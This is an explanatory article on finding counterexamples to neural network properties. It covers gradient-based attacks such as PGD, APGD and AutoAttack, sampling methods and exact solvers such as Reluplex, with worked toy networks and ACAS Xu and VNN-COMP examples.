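# Searching for counterexamples to neural network properties: gradient-based attacks and exact solvers

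## What is a counterexample to an input property?

Neural network verification studies whether a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some range, including untested ones. It usually deals with input properties, which are claims that every input in a given region yields an output satisfying a given condition. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition, and a single counterexample makes the claim false. The best-known kind is the adversarial example, an image that a classifier labels incorrectly after a change too slight for a person to see.

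Two families of methods search for counterexamples. Gradient-based attacks start from an input and change it step by step to bring the output closer to violating the property. Exact solvers turn the network into equations and inequalities and account for the whole input region, so with enough time they either find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

### Networks, regions and margins

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. Here the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes the rule for a whole layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_i holds the values of layer i, W_i its weights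 and B_i its biases. The output layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Because each ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many patches and the output is a linear function of the input on each patch.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers, one output and no biases. For the input (2, 1), the only neuron in the first hidden layer computes ReLU(2·1 + 1·(−1)) = 1. The two neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(1·(−2)) = 0 and ReLU(1·1) = 1, and the output is 1·0 + 2·1 = 2.

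An input property adds two things to the network: a region C of inputs and a condition on the output. It helps to squeeze the condition into a single number, the margin. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define it as h(x) = s(f(x)), where f is the network and s is a function of the output, chosen so that h(x) is positive when the condition holds at x. The property is then the statement that h(x) > 0 for all x in C, and the search for a counterexample comes down to one question:

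Is there an x in C with h(x) ≤ 0?

A margin of exactly zero counts as a violation, since the property demands a strictly positive one.

### Two properties

The property that researchers study most is robustness. An image classifier outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Take an image x₀ with the correct label y. The region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, which contains every input in which no single coordinate differs from x₀ by more than ε. The margin that Zhou and colleagues use is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others:

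h(x) = min over i ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_i(x))

Suppose the classifier scores a photograph of a cat at 4.1 for "cat" and 3.6 for "dog", with every other class lower, so the margin is 0.5. If it scores some image in the ball at 3.8 for "cat" and 3.9 for "dog", that image has a margin of at most −0.1 and is a counterexample.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with a realistic region size, ε = 1/255, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, this ε lets each number move up or down by up to one step of an ordinary 8-bit image file.

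The second property comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, too large for certified avionics hardware to hold comfortably, and then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that fit in less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, whereas image classifiers conventionally select the class with the highest.

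Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties for these networks. The third has the following region.

| Input | Meaning | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians |
| v_own | own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
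| v_int | speed of the intruder | at least 960 feet per second |

Since ψ cannot exceed π, the intruder is directly ahead and flying in almost the opposite direction. The gap closes at more than 1,900 feet per second, so the aircraft are less than a second or so from meeting. The condition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. The margin h(x) is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. A counterexample would be a set of five sensor readings, all within the bounds, for which the network advises the aircraft to carry on. Katz and colleagues checked 42 of the networks and proved that none has a counterexample, using just under eight hours of computing in total.

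### Why refuting is easier to check than proving

Someone who believes that an ACAS Xu network violates this property can prove it by giving five input values. Anyone else can check that the values lie within the bounds, run the network on them and compare the scores. Apart from rounding error, it doesn't matter whether the values came from a guess or a month of computing. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition of verification tools, relies on this check when two tools disagree about a property. The burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation, and the organisers run the network on the input it submitted.

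Testing individual inputs cannot prove that there is no counterexample in the region, which has infinitely many inputs. In the CIFAR-10 example, the region contains up to about 10^1465 images even if we count only those that a file can store, because each of 3,072 numbers can take up to three values. Earlier certification work on the aircraft system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this not enough to rule out faults in networks with continuous inputs.

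A proof therefore has to show by argument that the property holds for every input in the region. Sometimes the argument is short. Suppose both inputs to the toy network of Isac and colleagues range from 1 to 2, and the property requires the output to stay above −1. The output is a sum of two ReLU values with positive weights, so it is never negative and the property holds. Real networks mix positive and negative weights in every layer and rarely allow such a short argument.

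Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property built from linear constraints is NP-complete, which is a reason to expect that no general shortcut exists. Problems in the class NP are those where a "yes" comes with a short, quickly checkable piece of evidence, in this case the counterexample, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest of them. No such evidence is known for "no" in general. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that a way of producing short proofs for every "no" would amount to proving NP = coNP, a major open problem that may well have a negative answer. Some solvers do write out a proof of their "no" for a separate, simpler program to check, though these proofs can become extremely large. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends this approach because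 the solvers themselves are too complex to verify.

The asymmetry concerns checking an answer, and finding a counterexample can still be slow. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, took about 11 hours to find a counterexample to their eighth property on a single network. It took about 11 minutes per network, on average, to prove the third property.

### Sat, unsat and unknown

Verification tools report their results as "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", terms borrowed from logic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard language for posing verification problems, in which a query is a list of assertions about a network's inputs and outputs. The query is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. In verification, the assertions describe a counterexample, which is an input that lies in the region and whose output breaks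 the condition. "Satisfiable" therefore means that the property fails, which newcomers often find backwards.

- **sat**: a counterexample exists, and the tool returns it. The property is false.
- **unsat**: no counterexample exists. The property is true.
- **unknown**: the tool did not decide, often because it ran out of time.

A gradient-based attack can return only sat or unknown. It checks a limited number of inputs, so even if all of them satisfy the property, the rest of the region remains unexamined. It is used for falsification, which means showing that a property is false by producing a counterexample. An exact solver can also return unsat, and in principle it returns unknown only when it runs out of time or memory.

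Two entrants to the 2026 competition differ in when they answer unsat. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, first runs an attack. If the attack fails, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin and answers unsat only if that bound rules out a counterexample. SobolBox samples the network at many points, improves the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and on most benchmarks answers unsat if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. The true range may be wider, so this unsat is a well-informed guess, and the tool's developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. The competition awards 10 points for a correct sat or unsat and none for unknown, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

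### History and uses

The two kinds of search developed separately. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to look for the smallest change that would move an image to a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every sample they tried, for all the networks they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while optimised changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Solver-based checking already existed, but only for networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) made exhaustive search possible for image classifiers by replacing the continuous region with a finite set of points. In 2017,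 Reluplex handled the continuous region directly on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020, and the largest network in the 2026 edition has 138 million parameters.

Counterexamples are most directly useful for debugging. Reluplex found a counterexample to the eighth ACAS Xu property, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Sometimes the property is at fault instead. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to their second property on 35 of 36 networks. These networks could rank "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five advisories when the intruder was distant and much slower. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous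 advisory.

Counterexamples can also serve as training data. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of them into the training of a small digit classifier and reached a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with ordinary regularisation. The gain appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the hidden layers as well as for the images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds that the method was impractical at the time because every round of training required an optimisation that took a lot of computation. If a regulator or customer will accept a model only if it satisfies a property, one confirmed counterexample is sufficient reason to reject it.

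A series of searches can also measure how robust a network is. Around one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex found a counterexample within distance 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in about ten minutes that none exists within 0.025. The advisory therefore first changes at a distance between 0.025 and 0.05.

### An example network

The rest of the discussion uses one network with a single input, small enough to plot by hand:

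f(x) = 0.2 + x − 11·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.8)

The region is the interval [0, 1] and the property is f(x) > 0, so the margin is the output, h(x) = f(x). The formula fits the layered definition above because x equals ReLU(x) on this region, so f has one hidden layer of three neurons with output weights 1, −11 and 20, and an output bias of 0.2.

Both written ReLUs are zero below 0.7, so f rises with slope 1. At 0.7 the first switches on and the slope becomes 1 − 11 = −10. At 0.8 the second switches on and the slope becomes −10 + 20 = 10. The graph is straight between these points, so four values determine it.

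| x | f(x) | Slope to the next point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | −10 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.9 | |

The property is false, since f(0.8) = −0.1. From 0 to 0.7, the output rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and stays positive. From 0.7 to 0.8, it equals 0.9 − 10(x − 0.7), which reaches zero at x = 0.79. From 0.8 to 1, it equals −0.1 + 10(x − 0.8), which returns to zero at x = 0.81. The counterexamples are therefore exactly the interval [0.79, 0.81], including both endpoints.

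An input drawn uniformly at random from the region has a 2% chance of landing in that interval. Testing the evenly spaced inputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives the outputs 0.2, 0.45, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.9, all positive.

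## How does a gradient-based attack search for a counterexample?

A gradient-based attack changes the input x step by step to lower the margin h(x). Each entry of the gradient ∇h(x) is the rate at which the margin rises as the corresponding input coordinate increases. Moving each coordinate opposite to the sign of its entry lowers the margin, at least over short distances.

### Projected gradient descent

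The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a climb on the classifier's training loss. In terms of the margin, one step is

x_{t+1} = Π_C( x_t − α · sign(∇h(x_t)) )

Here α is the step size, sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and Π_C moves any point outside the region C to the nearest point in C. The whole attack goes as follows.

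1. Draw a starting input at random from the region.
2. Run the network on the current input and compute the margin. If it is zero or negative, stop and return the input.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin by backpropagation.
4. Move each coordinate by α against the sign of its gradient entry.
5. Project the result back onto the region.
6. Go back to 2. After a fixed number of steps without success, restart from a new random input.

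Backpropagation also computes the gradients used to train a network. The forward pass runs the network and records which ReLUs are on. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the output to the input, multiplying by the weights and leaving out every neuron that is off. On the example network, backpropagation returns the slopes worked out by hand, such as −10 at 0.78 and 10 at 0.83.

Using the sign of the gradient suits regions in which every coordinate has its own limit. If the gradient is (3, 0.01), a step along the raw gradient moves almost entirely in the first coordinate, although the second could also move by up to ε without restricting the first. A signed step moves both coordinates by α, and this is the direction of steepest descent for an ℓ∞ ball. The step's length is also the same whether the network's scores are in the tenths or the thousands.

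Projection is easy when the region is a box, because it only moves each coordinate that has overshot a bound back to that bound. In the example, a step of 0.05 to the left from 0.03 lands on −0.02, and projection moves it to 0. When inputs have different units, the step for each input has to be scaled to that input's range. In the third ACAS Xu property, a step of one eighth of the range would be 37.5 feet for the distance to the intruder and 0.015 radians for its angle.

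Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, which together take a few times as long as running the network once. A single backward pass gives the slope for every input variable, whether there are five or 3,072. Runs from different starting points are independent, so a GPU can process thousands of them as one batch.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. For five images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods are unlikely to do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated inputs with a much higher loss could still exist.

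### A run on the example network

The example network has such an isolated spot, the interval [0.79, 0.81]. Suppose the random start is 0.73 and the step size is 0.05.

| Step | x | f(x) | Slope | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.60 | −10 | right |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −10 | right |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 10 | left |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −10 | right |

From here on, the attack alternates between 0.78 and 0.83 as long as the step size stays the same. The slope gives the right direction every time, but the counterexamples lie between the two points and each step jumps over them. If the attack halves the step at 0.78, it moves to 0.805, where f = −0.05, which refutes the property.

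An attack that starts below 0.7 fails for another reason. The slope there is 1, so the attack moves downhill to the left and ends at 0, where f = 0.2.

### Refinements and the failures they repair

PGD improves on an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced in 2014. FGSM takes a single signed step of size ε from the original input. I-FGSM repeats the step with a smaller size, and PGD adds a random start and clips the result to the region (*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, 2025). A single step is reliable only if the network is close to linear over the whole region. In the example, the region is a ball of radius 0.5 around 0.5. The slope at 0.5 is 1, so FGSM steps straight to 0 and misses the counterexample. On a real image classifier, Inception v3, FGSM changed the label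 for 72.3% of images and I-FGSM changed it for all of them (Dong, Liao and colleagues, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, 2017).

**Momentum.** Dong and colleagues designed their attack, MI-FGSM, to keep the search from settling in poor local optima. It keeps a running total of past gradients, each scaled to the same size, and steps along the sign of that total, so a small bump that reverses the slope for a step or two no longer turns the search around. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that momentum prevents strongly oscillating updates.

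Momentum does not help the run that starts at 0.73. If past gradients keep their full weight, the attack moves to 0.78, 0.83 and 0.88, then returns to 0.73 and repeats the cycle. Every signed step still has length 0.05, so the attack visits only points that are a multiple of 0.05 from the start, and none of the points it reaches is a counterexample.

In measured results, momentum mostly helps images made for one network fool another. When Dong and colleagues attacked networks whose weights they knew, MI-FGSM, which uses momentum, and I-FGSM, which doesn't, both succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on all four networks. But images made for Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 48.8% of cases with momentum and 22.8% without. This advantage is of little use to a verification tool, which always has the weights of the network it is checking.

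**Automatic step sizes.** The failure in the example comes from the step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step as one of PGD's main weaknesses. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint improved the objective, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best value has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best input found so far.

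These rules repair the run from 0.73 as described above. With a budget of 100 steps, the first checkpoint comes after 22 moves. Only half of those moves, the ones into 0.78, lowered the margin. Because that is less than three quarters, the attack halves the step to 0.025 and returns to 0.78, the best point so far. Without APGD's momentum term, the next move would land on 0.805.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers trained to be robust. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images on which the attack fails, so a lower value means a stronger attack. APGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 to 37 of the classifiers, depending on the loss, but the average improvement was modest. With cross-entropy as the loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under APGD.

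The user still has to choose the number of steps. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, ran APGD for up to 500 steps on CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on larger ones. APGD often found its best point well after the usual limit, at a step that varied from image to image, and even the longer limits were sometimes too short.

**Margin losses.** Early attacks maximized the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the gradient of this loss is −(1 − p_y)∇h, where h is the margin. It points in the direction that decreases the margin fastest, but it is scaled by 1 − p_y = 1/(1 + e^h). This factor is 0.38 for a margin of 0.5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a margin of 20. A signed step ignores the size of the gradient, so a small nonzero factor does not change the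 step. But at a margin of 110, the factor is too small to represent as a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the attack stops changing the input.

Croce and Hein showed that the scale of a classifier's scores can affect how well a gradient-based attack works. In a published CIFAR-10 classifier with very large scores, nearly all entries of the gradient were zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing all scores by a constant made PGD far more effective, although it changes no label.

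An attack can instead run gradient descent on the margin itself. The commonly used Carlini–Wagner loss is the robustness margin with its sign reversed, −h(x). In Croce and Hein's comparison, replacing cross-entropy with this loss lowered the robust accuracy under the best fixed-step PGD from 54.84% to 50.42%, a much larger drop than automatic step sizes produced. They also proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the network doesn't change the loss. If the cat photograph from earlier scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 1.6 for the next class, the loss is −0.5/2.5 = −0.2, and it stays −0.2 if all scores grow a thousandfold. The plain and scaled margins performed similarly on average, but the plain margin sometimes did much worse on individual classifiers.

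**Ensembles.** Any single attack misses some counterexamples, and researchers who test their own defence may tune the attack badly without noticing. To address this, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the rescaled margin. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. Liang and colleagues note that it is weaker than APGD, but the ensemble includes it because it works differently. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they obtained a lower robust accuracy than the papers had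 reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

### Which attacks verification tools use now

Verification tools have adopted little of this beyond the margin loss. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, first runs PGD on the margin from a large batch of starting inputs (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). It later searches again on smaller pieces of the region. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the teams' descriptions of their own tools, several of which cover how the tool searches for counterexamples.

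| Tool (2026) | Search for counterexamples |
|---|---|
| SuperSimple | PGD |
| n2v | PGD |
| Agate | a "simple adversarial attack", run in parallel with its proof method |
| NNV | a fixed number of simulated inputs |
| ACT | random mutation of test inputs, stochastic optimisation |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation without gradients |

MI-FGSM, APGD and AutoAttack do not appear in any of the thirteen descriptions. An earlier verifier, described in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022), did run MI-FGSM, repeatedly and with varied settings. AutoAttack is still used to measure robustness. The toolbox VERONA, for instance, offers it alongside FGSM and PGD, according to its *How to guides*.

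The reason verifiers don't use AutoAttack may be that it was built for classifiers. Its rescaled margin needs at least three class scores, while a verifier has to accept any condition on the output, including one on a single number, as in the example network. The amount of computation is probably not the reason, since the standard version needs at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 plain evaluations per image, no more than a large batch of PGD runs.

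MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the 2026 documentation of α,β-CROWN's MATLAB interface, lists the default settings of α,β-CROWN's attack. The attack takes up to 100 steps from each of 64 random starts and stops at the first counterexample, so it computes at most 6,400 gradients. The step size is one eighth of the region's width, with a decay factor of 0.99. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, this step size is ε/4, the fixed step that most often did best in Croce and Hein's comparison.

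The example network shows why a plain signed attack with these settings still needs restarts. The first step is 0.125 long, and each later step is 1% shorter than the one before. Starting from 0.73, the attack moves to 0.855 and then back to 0.731. After 100 steps it is still moving back and forth, now between about 0.770 and 0.816, and it would need 29 more steps to reach a counterexample. A restart at 0.93 reaches a counterexample at 0.805 with its first step. The attack must stop there, because the next step would take it to 0.681, where the slope leads away from the counterexamples for good.

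Harder problems need more restarts. For the ACAS Xu networks, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* uses the developers' competition settings, with 10,000 restarts. At 100 steps each, the attack computes a million gradients. These networks have about 13,000 parameters, so the forward and backward passes require roughly 26 billion multiplications in total, which a modern GPU can in principle do in well under a second.

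### Searching without gradients

The simplest alternative is to draw inputs at random and check each one. PeregriNN, an exact solver (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, *PEREGRINN*, 2020), first checks uniform samples from the input region to catch clearly unsafe networks early. On the example network, each sample has a 2% chance of being a counterexample, so the chance of finding at least one is just over half with 35 samples and 99% with 228.

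Evenly spaced samples are more efficient than random ones. The 51 points 0, 0.02, 0.04, ..., 1 are certain to hit an interval of width 0.02, whereas 51 random points do so only 64% of the time. But an equally fine grid over the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network has 51⁵ points, or about 345 million. With thousands of inputs, sampling alone is hopeless unless counterexamples are very common. Even if they filled half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, the probability that a random image was a counterexample would be about 10⁻⁹²⁵. Practical methods therefore use the outputs of early samples to decide where to look next.

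#### Property-directed testing

*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Mohalik et al., 2021) turns the property into a simpler goal, such as making one output as large or as small as possible. If the property requires output 1 to stay below output 2, the search tries to maximise output 1. It draws a set of random inputs from the region and checks each against the full property. If none is a counterexample, it keeps the best few, then picks one of them and one input coordinate at random. It moves the bounds of that coordinate inward, to random positions between the chosen input and the rejected ones, and draws the next samples from the smaller box. The search ends when it finds a counterexample, runs out of time or has shrunk the box below a set size.

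Shrinking the box reduces the number of samples needed but can exclude the counterexamples. Suppose the first three samples on the example network are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.75, with outputs 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. If the search keeps only the sample with the lowest output, 0.1, the new upper bound falls between 0.1 and 0.75 and excludes every counterexample. If the third sample were 0.77 instead, its output of 0.2 would be the lowest, and the box would shrink towards the counterexamples.

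On the 45 ACAS Xu networks and ten properties, the method still found a counterexample in every case that other tools had reported as unsafe. In most of these cases it was faster than the exact solvers nnenum and Neurify, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The researchers said they avoided gradients because a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks and because sampling works with any activation function. The first reason matters little in practice, because the kinks take up no volume and a random input almost never falls on one.

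#### SobolBox

SobolBox and its predecessor, BoxRL-NNV, combine even sampling with local optimisation. BoxRL-NNV (Das, 2025) draws 20 samples per input, or 100 for an ACAS Xu network, and spreads them across the range of every input. It then starts L-BFGS-B, a version of the optimiser Szegedy and colleagues used, adapted to stay within bounds, from the most promising region. In a trial of 50 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties, it reported counterexamples for 15, reported the property as true for 20 and left 15 undecided. The whole trial took about five minutes without a GPU.

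The 20 "true" answers are less dependable than the 15 violations. Two of the "true" answers are for the second ACAS Xu property, on networks among the 36 that Katz and colleagues tested. Reluplex found counterexamples to that property on 35 of the 36, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

SobolBox first checks points from a Sobol sequence, which fill a box more evenly than random points would. If none is a counterexample, it refines the points with the most extreme outputs. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of points around the region, pulling each towards the best place it has visited and the best place the group has found. L-BFGS-B then descends from promising points to the nearest optimum. Finally, the tool searches around each optimum for a violation. The design assumes that any violations lie close to the extremes of the outputs.

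#### When can this replace gradients?

The number of inputs matters most. L-BFGS-B needs gradients, which backpropagation computes with one forward and one backward pass. A tool that treats the network as a black box has to estimate them by changing one input at a time and comparing the outputs. Each gradient then takes six evaluations for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image. SobolBox's 2026 benchmarks are consistent with this limitation: seven of the eleven it entered have at most 100 inputs, and it did not enter CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Its sampling method supports at most 21,201 inputs, which rules out the competition's largest network, with about 150,000.

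When a network has few inputs, a search without gradients is a reasonable substitute, and its evenly spread samples can land in regions that following the gradient would not reach. In the example network, a sample at 0.8 finds the counterexample immediately, while every PGD run that starts below 0.7 with small steps moves away from it.

Gradients are sometimes unusable, regardless of how many inputs the network has. The user may be able to run the network but have no access to its weights, or the inputs may be restricted to 0 and 1, a case for which SobolBox has a separate discrete search. Gradients also fail on the competition's traffic-sign networks, which use the sign function as an activation. Its output is constant except for a jump at zero, so backpropagation returns a slope of zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow unless the tool substitutes an artificial slope.

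## How is a complicated property turned into something an attack can minimise?

An attack searches for a counterexample by lowering a single number, the margin. For robustness, the margin is the gap between two scores. Other properties combine several conditions, compare two inputs or span several runs of a network, so someone first has to translate them into a margin. The choice of translation affects how well the attack works.

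### From logical conditions to one margin

A counterexample is an input x that produces an unsafe output, and each requirement it must meet becomes a constraint of the form c_i(x) ≤ 0. For example, "output 1 is at most output 2" becomes y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.

- If a counterexample must meet every constraint, the margin is the largest of them, h(x) = max c_i(x). The largest is zero or negative only when all of them are.
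- If meeting any one constraint is enough, the margin is the smallest, h(x) = min c_i(x).

The two margins introduced earlier follow this rule. An image is a counterexample to robustness if any wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, so the margin is a minimum over the wrong classes. An input is a counterexample to the third ACAS Xu property if "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories, so that margin is the maximum of four differences.

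Maxima and minima can also be nested. In an object-detection benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, an image is safe if at least one bounding box still identifies the object with enough confidence. A counterexample must make every box fail, and a box fails if its confidence is too low or if another class outscores the right one. The margin is a maximum, over the network's 845 output boxes, of a minimum over the ways each box can fail.

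The constraints may also refer to values inside the network. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) considers properties that require a certain label whenever a set of concepts is present. Each concept corresponds to a half-space in a hidden layer. A counterexample must contain all the concepts and still get a different label, so its margin is again a maximum.

Multiplying a constraint by a positive number doesn't change which inputs satisfy it, but it can change which constraint is the largest. If one constraint is in feet and another in radians, the one in feet will usually be the largest, so it helps to scale them to similar ranges.

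### A three-output example

Take a network with two inputs, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and three outputs that happen to be linear on this region:

y₁ = u + v − 0.3, y₂ = 2v − u, y₃ = 2u − v

The property is that output 1 is never the lowest. A counterexample needs y₁ ≤ y₂ and y₁ ≤ y₃, which gives two constraints:

c₁ = y₁ − y₂ = 2u − v − 0.3
c₂ = y₁ − y₃ = 2v − u − 0.3

The margin is max(c₁, c₂). At (0.2, 0.2) both constraints equal −0.1, so this input is a counterexample. Counterexamples fill 4.5% of the square, in the corner near (0, 0).

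Backpropagation through a maximum passes the gradient only to the largest entry, known as the active constraint. The gradient of c₁ is (2, −1) and that of c₂ is (−1, 2). Here is PGD with signed steps of 0.1.

| Step | (u, v) | c₁ | c₂ | Active | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.1 | c₁ | u down, v up |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.4 | c₂ | u up, v down |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.1 | c₁ | u down, v up |

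The attack alternates between two points, and smaller steps do not help. Each step lowers one input and raises the other by the same amount, so u + v stays at 1.1, where the margin is never below 0.25. Lowering both inputs would reduce both constraints, but neither signed gradient points in that direction. The attack fails the same way from any starting point with u + v above 0.6, a region that covers 82% of the square.

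Steps along the raw gradient do better here. With a step of 0.1 times the gradient, the search zigzags from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6), then to (0.5, 0.4), and reaches a counterexample at (0.2, 0.1) after eight steps.

A minimum creates a different problem, because the gradient depends only on the unsafe outcome that is currently closest. If a classifier gives the correct class a score of 2.0 and two others 1.5 and 0.4, the class at 0.4 has no effect on the gradient. The attack therefore tries to raise the class at 1.5 above the correct one, which may be impossible anywhere in the region even though it is possible for the class at 0.4. Running a separate attack for each wrong class avoids this, but requires 99 attacks per image on a 100-class dataset.

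### Smoother combinations

A smooth substitute for the maximum lets every constraint influence the direction. The usual one is the log-sum-exp function,

h_k(x) = (1/k) · log(Σ exp(k·c_i(x)))

Its gradient is a weighted average of the constraints' gradients, with the most weight on the largest constraint. With k = 2, the weights at (0.6, 0.5) are 0.65 and 0.35, and the averaged gradient is about (0.94, 0.06). Both entries are positive, so signed steps now lower both inputs, and four of them reach the counterexample at (0.2, 0.1).

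Log-sum-exp exceeds the true maximum by up to log(n)/k for n constraints, which is 0.35 here. In this example, h₂ is positive on the whole square, even at the counterexamples, with a minimum of about 0.05. A tool that checked only h₂ would therefore find no counterexamples, so it has to use h_k only to choose the search direction and check the original constraints at every step. A larger k reduces the error but brings back the sharp maximum, and from this starting point the attack gets stuck again once k exceeds about 2.3.

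Another option is to add up the positive parts, ReLU(c₁) + ReLU(c₂). This sum is zero exactly at the counterexamples, so it needs no correction. Its gradient includes every constraint the input doesn't yet meet, but a constraint drops out as soon as the input meets it. From (0.6, 0.5), a signed step leads to (0.5, 0.4), where c₂ reaches zero and drops out. The attack then alternates between (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) until it halves the step, after which it reaches a counterexample at (0.3, 0.3).

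### Turning any property into robustness

A tool can modify the network so that an ordinary robustness attack applies, which avoids the need to design a margin for each property. David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer took this approach in their 2021 tool DNNF, which searches for counterexamples but cannot prove a property. Its entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) used a custom PGD attack, but it can also run attacks from the Python packages Foolbox and CleverHans.

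*DNNV* (2021), which describes the framework DNNF builds on, sets out the reduction.

1. Negate the property to get a description of its counterexamples. Rewrite this as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear inequalities that must all hold.
2. For each alternative, append extra layers to the network. The extended network has two outputs, and the first is less than or equal to the second exactly when all the inequalities hold.
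3. Search each extended network for an input in the unit cube, [0, 1]ⁿ, at which the first output does not exceed the second.

The unit cube is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around its centre, so step 3 is a robustness problem for a two-class classifier. The original property holds if and only if all the new robustness properties hold.

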